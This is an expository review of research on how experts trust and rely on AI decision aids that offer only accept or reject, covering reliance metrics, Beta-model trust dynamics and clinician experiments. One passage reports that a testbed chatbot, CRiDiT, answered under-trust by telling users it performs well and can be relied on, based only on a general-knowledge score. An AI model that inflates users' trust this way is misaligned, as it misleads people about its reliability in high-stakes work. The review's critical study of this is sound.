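# Experts' trust in AI predictions they can only accept or reject, and the effect of letting them correct the reasoning

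## What accept-or-reject interfaces ask of experts, and how trust and reliance are measured

AI decision aids give a person a prediction to use in a decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay a loan. In medicine, lending and criminal justice, the person usually makes the final decision. Many of these aids let the user only accept or reject the prediction, a design called an accept-or-reject interface.

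A dermatologist might be shown a photograph of a mole with the word "malignant", two findings (irregular border, several colours) and two buttons, "accept" and "reject". She thinks the border is regular, but she has no way to enter that. She may still think the mole is malignant, because the patient says it has doubled in size since spring. She then has to record either agreement with a finding she believes is false or disagreement with a diagnosis she shares.

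Experiments use much the same screens. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) showed 150 people pictures of animals. A line of text gave the AI's identification, such as "kakapo", and participants marked it as accurate or inaccurate. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, describe this as the most common arrangement and call it one-way, because the user cannot refine the output, add a label or improve the model in any other way. The review *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) covers 105 articles, whose experiments contain 131 distinct sequences of interaction. The AI's answer appeared together with the case in 67 of these, and after users had given their own answer in 28.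 Users could feed corrections or new information back to the AI in only nine.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots and industrial control rooms, which Lee and See drew together in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is how the person then uses the agent's help. People often rely on what they trust, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision.

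Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how dependable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

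Lee and See also describe two properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution if it rises and falls with the system's capability, and high specificity if it applies to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. Suppose a skin-lesion model is excellent on common moles and poor on rare ones. A dermatologist who trusts it moderately on both may be well calibrated on average but trust it too little on common moles and too much on rare ones.

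### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Researchers usually define reliance case by case. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
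| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

One source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm, often after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

An example shows how much the four cells matter. An AI makes predictions in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Each case has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction produces the correct decision. Two experts each accept 80 predictions.

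| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right prediction | 76 | 64 |
| Rejects a right prediction | 4 | 16 |
| Accepts a wrong prediction | 4 | 16 |
| Rejects a wrong prediction | 16 | 4 |
| **Correct final decisions** | **92** | **68** |

Expert A gets 12 more decisions right than the AI alone. Expert B would have done better to accept every prediction, which gives 80 right decisions. B's score of 68 is what random acceptance would be expected to produce. Someone who accepts 80% of the predictions at random will on average accept 64 of the 80 right ones and reject 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give a general formula for users who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right with frequency p and the user accepts with frequency a, the user's expected accuracy is a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

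They also show that, with these numbers, an 80% acceptance rate is compatible with anything from 60 to 100 correct decisions. A perfect score requires an acceptance rate equal to the AI's accuracy, but so many bad patterns of acceptance produce the same rate that it is no evidence of calibration on its own.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this point by comparing a real decision-maker with an ideal one who makes the best possible use of the same information. Reliance loss is the payoff a person gives up by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the payoff given up by following it in the wrong cases, whatever the rate. Both measures count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, a detail the example above leaves out. The 24 decisions that separate A from B reflect discrimination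 loss, since both accept equally often. The remedy depends on which loss is larger. A person who misjudges the AI's overall accuracy may only need to see its accuracy figures. Someone who knows those figures and still overrides the AI in the wrong cases needs a reason to look harder at each case, or a better display of the evidence.

Guo and colleagues also object, with some justification, to the case-by-case definitions in the table, which classify each acceptance by its outcome. An expert who accepts a wrong prediction has over-relied by definition, even if all the visible evidence favoured it and the choice was reasonable. The definitions can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too little. Yet in several experiments most of the lost performance came from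 accepting wrong advice, which the table counts as following the AI too much. The table also treats all errors alike, whether the expert's own judgement was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely. The case-by-case terms are still widely used, and they are serviceable as long as one remembers that they describe outcomes.

### What the common measures miss

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those, 41 used self-reports such as rating scales, 17 observed behaviour, and 6 used a calibration metric (some studies used more than one method). Questionnaires measure only attitudes. If a new display raises clinicians' trust ratings, they may be accepting more correct advice, more wrong advice, or the same advice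 as before. Strong and colleagues therefore warn against treating higher reported trust as evidence of calibrated reliance, and recommend measuring ratings, behaviour and correctness together.

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's. Its weakness is that people also agree with an AI when they already know the answer. Pareek and colleagues dealt with this by including animals that few people can name, such as the markhor and the perentie, and, in a parallel task with another 150 people, shapes they had invented for the study. A participant who agrees that a shape is a "pyrangle" cannot be drawing on prior knowledge. This method works well for lay people in a laboratory, but it is of little use for studying experts at their own work, because they are there to apply what they already know.

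Switching measures the influence of the advice more directly, though it doesn't show whether switching was a good idea. Users answer first, then see the AI's prediction, then answer again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula for the switch fraction as the number of times users switched to the AI's answer divided by the number of cases in which they initially disagreed with it.

Suppose two more experts, C and D, use the same AI, which is right in 80 of 100 cases. Each expert initially disagrees with it in 30 cases, of which the AI is right in 18 and the expert in 12. C switches to the AI's answer in 12 of the 18 cases where the AI is right and in 3 of the 12 where it is wrong. D switches in 6 of the 18 and 9 of the 12. Both switch in 15 of 30 cases, a switch fraction of 50%, but C finishes with 83 correct decisions and D with 71.

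Two newer measures distinguish C from D. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) traces them to 2023 work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switches to the AI's answer when the user's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. C scores 67% and D 33%. Relative self-reliance is how often the user keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. C scores 75% and D 25%. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

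These ratios leave out the 70 cases in which the expert's first answer already matched the AI's because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, reliance can't be inferred from a decision that both reached separately. In the example, 8 of those 70 shared answers are wrong. In a clinic, nobody would question these mistakes, and neither ratio would change if there were none of them or twice as many.

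To measure switching or either of the two ratios, researchers need a first answer from the user, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people make no independent judgement before the AI's advice appears, and that asking for one may anchor them to it. Researchers can therefore measure reliance most precisely in a procedure that differs from much everyday use.

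Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is what an employer or a patient cares about most, and 16 of the 22 studies reported it. It doesn't show how people reached those decisions. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, a user who accepts every prediction gets 80 right but adds nothing to the AI. Another user also gets 80 right by accepting 60 correct predictions and overriding the other 40, half of them wrongly. This user catches all 20 of the AI's errors but also rejects 20 correct predictions. An explanation or a new interface can raise accuracy just by getting people to accept more predictions, right or wrong, provided the AI is better than chance.

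### Why experts are a special case

Most of the evidence on reliance comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used lay people or crowd workers, and about half of the 22 acknowledged this as a limitation. This matters because experts can often see an error for themselves. If an AI labels a mole "malignant", a dermatologist can check the mole's border, while a lay person has little to go on except the AI's reputation and how it presents its answer.

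Gomez and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which experienced users ignored wrong recommendations even when overriding them took extra effort, while novices were more likely to follow the AI blindly. But they also cite an experiment in which people who were good at a task still followed wrong recommendations. Strong and colleagues found a few healthcare studies suggesting that junior doctors and non-specialists may benefit from AI help but also be more prone to accept it uncritically.

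Experts also face some cases outside their expertise. In a study by Pareek and colleagues, participants could judge the AI's predictions about cats and horses but not about obscure animals. When the AI began to fail on familiar animals, they relied on it less for unfamiliar ones too. A dermatologist who sees the model misjudge an ordinary mole might reasonably rely on it less for a rare tumour, but whether that is right depends on whether the model's errors in the two kinds of case are related. The participants were lay people and the AI was simulated, so the study can only suggest how specialists behave.

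An expert who knows that a prediction is wrong may also know which part of it is wrong, but an interface that only offers accept or reject gives them no way to record this.

### What users may be allowed to change

Other interfaces let users act on some part of the prediction or of the process behind it. Some changes make the system recompute its answer at once, while others serve as feedback for improving it later. For the dermatologist, the options would be these:

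- **The output.** She lowers the model's estimated chance of malignancy from 80% to 60%.
- **The inputs.** She corrects the patient's age or supplies a sharper photograph, and the model runs again.
- **The intermediate concepts.** She changes "irregular border" to "regular border". This is possible in a concept bottleneck model, which first detects features people can name and then predicts from those features alone. Such a change is an intervention, and the model recomputes its prediction from the corrected feature.
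- **The rules.** She rewrites a rule such as "if the border is irregular and the mole has several colours, then malignant". A set of rules that changes the model's output when the user rewrites it is an editable explanation.
- **The written reasoning.** She edits the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer, and the model continues from her version.
- **The model itself, through retraining.** Her correction goes into the data from which developers train the next version, so it may help later patients and leave today's prediction as it was.

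## Models of how trust changes from one decision to the next

An expert who uses the same accept-or-reject interface every day judges each new prediction partly by how the earlier ones turned out. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a loop. The user starts with a mental model of the AI, meaning expectations about when it is right. The AI gives an answer and a confidence percentage. The user accepts the answer, or rejects it and finds one another way. Then the user learns whether the AI was right, revises the mental model and uses it in the next case.

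The confidence figure is useful only if it matches the AI's record, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An AI can fail at this by being wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

### What a few confident errors do

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested both failures with online workers and a simulated question-answering system. The questions were about invented facts, such as which painting turned up in a hidden vault in 2020, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each of 60 questions, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, said whether they thought the answer was correct, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They were then told whether the AI's answer was correct.

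For a control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, with a confidence of 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. A second group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more like the first ten. This group bet 5 cents on average, against 7 cents in the control group, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, against 89%. A comparison of each person's bets before and after the errors showed a drop of 1.4 cents.

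Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, questions 41–60 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, questions 41–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
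| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

One confident error had no statistically reliable effect on bets, three lowered them, and more than five lowered them no further. After five errors, bets had still not recovered when the experiment ended 45 questions later. By the last 20 questions, these participants had recovered enough judgement to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they still bet about a fifth less.

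Sessions averaged under seven minutes, so the study shows only that trust did not recover within a few minutes of use. The bet is also an odd measure of trust, because people bet on their own judgement and could stake the full 10 cents when they were sure the AI was wrong. A low bet therefore shows that a person doubts their ability to judge whether the AI is right, which isn't quite the same as doubting the AI.

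Correct answers given with low confidence also reduced earnings, though by less than confident errors did. After five such answers, participants earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after five confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. In another experiment, which mixed trivia and mathematics questions, confident errors on one type of question lowered bets on that type by 0.94 cents and on the other by 0.53 cents. Pareek and colleagues' animal experiment showed a similar spillover.

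### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn the updating step into arithmetic. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which here work like running scores for and against the AI. The predicted level of trust is the distribution's mean:

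trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, wₛ, to α, and each failure adds a separate fixed amount, w_f, to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected before seeing the AI work.

Suppose a user starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and that a success counts 1 and a failure 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
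| After six successes in a row | 14 | 5 | 0.74 |
| After twelve successes in a row | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

A single failure takes twelve straight successes to undo. An AI that is right 80% of the time needs 15 cases on average to produce twelve successes, and the other three cases are new failures. This user's trust is therefore unlikely to get back to 0.80 and stay there. Guo and Yang show that if the AI is right with frequency r, trust settles in the long run at

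r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)

With r = 0.8 and weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust settles at 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57. The user ends up trusting an AI that is right in four cases out of five as if it were right in slightly more than half. More experience doesn't correct this, because trust converges to 0.57. Trust would settle at 0.80 only if the AI were right about 92% of the time, or if the user gave successes and failures equal weight.

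The formula also makes trust change less with each case as cases accumulate. The first failure in the example lowers trust by 0.18. After 100 cases, 80 of them successes, another failure lowers it by about 0.01. An experienced user would therefore be slow to notice if the AI started to get worse, though the model's assumption of constant reliability rules out such a decline.

### How closely people follow the count

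Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people, aged 24 on average, who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' warnings of possible threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used the first ten ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest, with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had larger errors of 0.101 and 0.139. Failures carried more weight than successes for most people, although the three-to-one ratio above is only an illustration. The model didn't fit one group whose trust swung up and down throughout, or four participants who reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

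Other data support the prediction that trust stabilizes. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people who received feedback after each of 16 sets of problems changed their assessment of an AI quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

The size of each step is harder to predict. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with a simulated AI. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In each of 30 trials, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer either way, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as a Beta model with equal weights implies. Estimates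 also carried over between tasks. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher, though the AI's accuracy on the first task did little to predict its accuracy on the second.

The "half as far" figure averages very different responses. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the same team reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the estimates did not move at all after feedback. The rest moved nearly as far as the Beta model implies. A flat line fit about a third of the individual sequences better than any other model they tried. Among models in which beliefs do change, the one that fit best most often had separate responses to good and bad news, as in Guo and Yang's version. Ten trials per task are too few to be sure which model describes each sequence, and people may change their minds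 slightly without moving the slider. Even so, average trust can change smoothly while many people ignore the feedback.

The running count also leaves out the AI's confidence. Under this model, trust should rise after any right answer, even one given with low confidence. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, however, right answers given with low confidence lowered people's bets. Participants seem to have been learning whether they could rely on the confidence figure, as well as how often the AI was right. None of these studies tested experts doing their own work; researchers have tracked clinicians' trust in separate experiments.

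### When the outcome stays hidden

In all these models, trust changes only when the user finds out whether the AI was right. Without that feedback, α and β keep their starting values, and a user who began with a trust of 0.80 stays at 0.80 however accurate the AI is.

People behaved much like this in experiments reported by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants (123 psychology students in the first experiment) answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue always for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful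 one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

The questions were hard enough that students in a pilot study got only 47% right, so participants had little chance of spotting a bad argument. Experts can at least compare the AI's answer with their own. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a study by Lu and Yin, which found that when people had little information about the AI's accuracy, their reliance on it depended heavily on how often it agreed with them.

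Whether an AI agrees with the expert is a poor measure of whether it is right. If an expert and an AI choose between two possible answers, are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree in 68% of cases. If the expert counts each agreement as a success and each disagreement as a failure, trust under the long-run formula is 0.68 with equal weights, and 0.41 with a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures. If the AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the expert, they never disagree, and trust rises towards 1.

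In many jobs, people learn the outcome only if someone acts on the advice. A loan officer who turns down an applicant the AI recommended never learns whether that person would have repaid. Guo and Yang don't cover this case, but their model is easy to extend to it. Suppose the user from the earlier example accepts advice only while her trust is above 0.60, and sees outcomes only for advice she accepts. If the AI's first two answers are wrong, her trust falls to 0.50. She then stops accepting advice and sees no more outcomes, so her trust stays at 0.50. Even with a better start, her trust is heading for 0.57, so it will eventually fall below 0.60 and stop changing. A user who trusts the AI too much keeps accepting its advice and seeing its mistakes, so her trust doesn't get stuck in this way. Hidden outcomes therefore tend to preserve under-trust more than over-trust.

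Showing users what happened in the cases where they rejected the AI would get them out of the trap, and Biswas and colleagues' participants were shown these outcomes. That information often doesn't exist outside experiments. The dermatologist gets a laboratory result only if she biopsies the mole, whether she accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

### Attempts to track calibration during use

A system could warn users when their trust in an AI drifts from the level it warrants. Henrique and Santos propose an indicator that shows whether to trust the human's opinion and whether to trust the AI's. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses an option based on the details of a case, observes the reward and adjusts its later choices. They measure miscalibration as lost reward, the difference between the reward for the best possible decisions and the reward the team received.

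The researchers replayed recorded decisions from three earlier studies. In one of these, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions from colonoscopy videos. Each right diagnosis counted as one point and each wrong one as minus one. The doctors scored 5,229 out of a possible 8,619 alone and 5,979 with the AI's advice, while the AI alone scored 6,303. The best version of the indicator reached about 7,858, or roughly 96% correct diagnoses, compared with 85% for the doctors with AI advice.

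That is a large gain, but it is hard to attribute to better trust, because the bandit produces its own diagnosis. It takes in the doctor's opinion, the AI's opinion and other details, and learns from the true diagnoses. When the doctor and the AI are both wrong, the measure counts the loss as miscalibrated trust, even though there was no correct advice to accept. The choice of algorithm also mattered a great deal, since another version scored 4,380, worse than the doctors alone. Henrique and Santos didn't test the indicator on people making live decisions, and it needs prompt, accurate data on outcomes, which many users lack.

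In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) tried to predict trust when feedback arrives late. In five sessions with two days between them, 53 volunteers searched images for soldiers, saw an AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Feedback came the day after each session. One group saw the scores of the person, the AI and the final decisions, another saw explanations of six cases, and a third saw only a ranking of participants.

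A decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of tests to the data, explained about 70% of the variation in reported trust. It relied mostly on each participant's identity and initial trust in the AI. Removing initial trust lowered the figure to 52%, while removing any single measure of feedback changed it by about two points at most. Because the tree used each participant's identity, the result is weak evidence of how well it would predict a new person's trust. Fer and colleagues also excluded the first session, when most of the learning may have taken place, because ratings varied so much in it. The tree predicts how much people trust the AI but not whether that trust is justified.

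In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot testbed to try to answer that question while people work. The chatbot keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for the machine's trustworthiness and one for the user's trust. It reports over-trust or under-trust when the scores differ by more than a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal work, across 144 recorded steps.

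All 15 sessions started in under-trust, before anyone had typed a question. The machine's score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general-knowledge test. The users' scores came from a questionnaire and started at 0.658 on average, with none above 0.746. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the under-trust was built in. The mistake could matter in a deployed product, because the chatbot's standard response to under-trust was to tell users that it performs well in general and that they can rely on it, which would have urged them to trust it with legal work based on a general-knowledge test.

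Later readings are hard to interpret too. The machine's score fell 25 times after a flaw in its output, and 16 of those times the user's score didn't change. The users may have missed the flaws, or noticed them and not cared. The machine's score isn't a firm standard either, because a human observer decided by hand how serious each flaw was.

### When there is no known right answer

Any measure of calibration needs a figure for how much trust the AI deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that for many decisions no such figure exists. They imagine a hiker at a fork in thick fog, with a storm on the way. An AI correctly says the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. The path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI's claim about distance,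 but distance was the wrong thing to ask about.

According to Benk and Sokol, calibration presupposes that someone can tell whether the AI's output was correct, that the aims and options are fixed in advance, and that the standard of success doesn't change while the person uses the AI. They call problems that meet these conditions small-world problems. In large-world problems, people don't know all the possible outcomes, or even what they want. An AI may itself change what the user wants, and with it the standard for judging the AI. Benk and Sokol add that with an accept-or-reject interface, the AI has in effect already made the choice.

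The best reply is the decision-theoretic approach of Guo and colleagues. Their payoff can include shelter as well as distance, and they judge a choice by the information available at the time, so an injury alone doesn't prove that the hiker chose badly. Benk and Sokol answer that someone must first list the outcomes and put a value on each, which is the hard part of a large-world problem.

Both sides are right about different decisions. A pathologist can usually determine whether a mole is malignant, and a borrower either repays a loan or doesn't. Calibration makes sense for predictions like these, even if the answer comes late or, in some cases, never. Benk and Sokol accept it for well-defined problems, but their objection is stronger when an aid recommends an action. If it advises removing a probably harmless mole from a frail 90-year-old patient, the right response depends on how she weighs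 a small risk of cancer against surgery, and she may not know until she has talked it through with the dermatologist.

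## Experiments in which clinicians accept or reject AI advice over a series of cases

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians could only accept or reject the AI's recommendations. Each person worked through 21 short descriptions of fictional patients with common complaints. Each description came with a diagnosis and a recommendation, which was right in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11.

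For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants learned whether the recommendation was right only after submitting these answers. They gained 10 points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 otherwise.

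| | Accepted | Rejected or left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| **Right recommendations (680)** | 568 (83.5%) | 112 (16.5%) |
| **Wrong recommendations (748)** | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |

By this measure, the clinicians made the right choice in 66% of cases. Accepting all the advice would have been right in 48% of cases, and rejecting it all in 52%. Accepting advice at random, but as often as the clinicians did, would have been right in about 49%. The clinicians could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but 77% of their mistakes came from accepting wrong advice.

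### Lower trust in advice that people still accepted

Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about three quarters of a point lower than in right ones (β = −0.772, 95% confidence interval −1.036 to −0.507). The estimate adjusts for the case's position in the series, how difficult participants found it, and differences between participants such as experience. Participants gave these ratings before receiving feedback, so they were probably reacting to something implausible in the advice.

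Lower trust in wrong advice doesn't guarantee that people will reject it, as Choudhury and colleagues conclude, but the gap between attitude and behaviour is smaller than this suggests. For a nurse with up to ten years' experience and an easier case, their model estimates trust at about 4.8 for correct advice and 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for wrong advice. Someone who half trusts a recommendation and can only accept or reject it could do either, and participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

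The accept-or-reject question also came first on the screen, so some people may have chosen ratings to fit the decision they had just made. Choudhury and colleagues didn't test whether individuals accepted recommendations they had rated poorly. The two buttons also left no way to accept only part of an AI's recommendation, which intensive-care staff often did in a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues.

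An exploratory analysis suggests that more experienced and more self-confident participants were better at noticing the AI's errors. The gap between their trust in right and wrong advice was wider, by 0.70 points among those with more than ten years' experience. The gap was 0.33 points narrower for cases that participants found harder, which are the cases where a clinician most needs help. With only 68 participants, these results need testing in a larger study.

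### How trust changed over 21 cases

Choudhury and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of two series of cases, with 34 people in each. Both series began with four correct AI recommendations, followed by two incorrect ones.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, case 1 | 5.04 | 4.80 |
| Average trust, case 5 (first wrong recommendation) | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| Average trust, case 21 | 3.21 | 4.32 |
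| Estimated change per case | −0.056 | +0.004 |
| Time limit per case | None | 45 seconds |
| Participants with over ten years' experience | 13 of 34 | 25 of 34 |

In series A, trust rose to 5.38 by case 4, then fell to 3.56 at case 5, where the AI gave its first wrong recommendation. Participants rated their trust before they found out that the recommendation was wrong, and only 28 of the 68 accepted it. The fall therefore shows that many people recognised bad advice, even after four good recommendations in a row. Any damage to their trust in the AI as a whole would appear only in later ratings.

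In series A, trust ratings fell by 0.056 points per case, or about 1.1 points from the first case to the last, after adjusting for which recommendations were wrong. In series B, the estimated change could not be distinguished from zero. The combined estimate, a fall of 0.027 points per case, describes neither group well.

Trust fell only in series A, although both groups saw 11 errors, which suggests that errors don't steadily wear trust down. The study can't establish why the results differed, because the two series used different patients, a different order of right and wrong advice after case 8, and different time limits. By chance, series B also had far more experienced participants. Even in series A, most people still accepted the AI's advice when both series returned to right advice at case 17: 25 of 34 did so, compared with 28 of 34 in series B.

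The fall in trust may also have been justified. The AI was right in all of the first four cases but in only six of the next 17, so its cumulative accuracy fell from 100% after four cases to 67% after six and 48% at the end. Anyone who kept count had good reason to trust it less by the end. Under Guo and Yang's Beta model, a person who began with trust of 0.80 and gave successes and failures equal weight would finish at 0.58.

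The people in series B were not necessarily too slow to learn, even if they seem so by that standard. The questions were about each recommendation, not the AI in general, so someone who judged every recommendation on its merits could reasonably show no trend at all. Participants did seem to carry something over between cases, since for each extra point of trust they gave one recommendation, they gave the next one 0.27 points more. This could be a lingering impression of the AI, or some people may just give high ratings to everything.

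### Missing answers and other weaknesses

Fifty accept-or-reject answers are missing, all from series B. Choudhury and colleagues counted them as rejections, assuming that anyone who trusted the advice enough to act on it would have accepted it within 45 seconds. Without the missing answers, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and rejected 13.2% of right ones (under-reliance). Excluding these answers hardly changes the over-reliance figure but lowers the under-reliance figure. In series B alone, the rejection rate for right advice falls from 17.6% to 10.8%.

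The people with missing accept-or-reject decisions still answered the trust and difficulty questions for all 50 cases, and the trust questions came after the accept-or-reject question on the screen, so lack of time does not obviously explain the gaps. Their trust ratings would have been a better guide to the missing decisions than a single rule for all of them.

The fixed order is a more serious problem. Each recommendation always came with the same patient at the same point in the series, so the lower trust in wrong advice may partly reflect the cases it came with. The researchers also didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

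The task differed from the participants' normal work. Nurses, for example, don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care. GPT-4 drafted the cases using a 2010 textbook, and one physician reviewed them. Participants came from a commercial survey panel, and nobody checked their professional licences. The AI aid was wrong more than half the time. Clinicians would be unlikely to keep using such an aid, and acceptance rates could be quite different with a more accurate one.

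### Dermatologists who kept their first answers

Specialists in another experiment seem to have made the opposite mistake. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. For each image, the dermatologists placed a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's placement and could move their own. They knew that the AI was 80% accurate overall, but they got no feedback until the end. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 24 images, which appeared in a random order.

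When the doctors' first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, while copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

Part of this stubbornness comes from the scoring. Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60, the middle of the scale, as wrong. A doctor who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had taken the advice seriously but still counted as having ignored it. The scoring can't explain all of the stubbornness, because on average the doctors moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position. They also had no way to learn during the task that the AI was doing better than they were.

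Doctors who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so more trust would not have solved the problem. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far doctors moved towards the AI. More experienced doctors relied on the AI slightly less, but those with five years' experience or less gained no more from its help than the others.

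The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show that nurses follow an AI and specialists ignore it. Choudhury and colleagues recorded only a final decision, while Küper and colleagues also recorded the doctor's answer before the AI's advice appeared. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists' final answers were also wrong in 625 of 1,115 cases, or 56%. That is close to the 50% of wrong recommendations that Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted, although some of the 625 were uncertain answers in the middle of the scale. In 543 of the 625, the doctor's first answer was already wrong.

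Without the first answers, those 543 cases could easily be mistaken for over-reliance. Likewise, the nurses and physicians might have misdiagnosed on their own some of the 374 cases in which they accepted a wrong recommendation. The real difference between the groups could be much smaller than in the headline figures, and measuring it would require an experiment that gave both groups the same task and interface.

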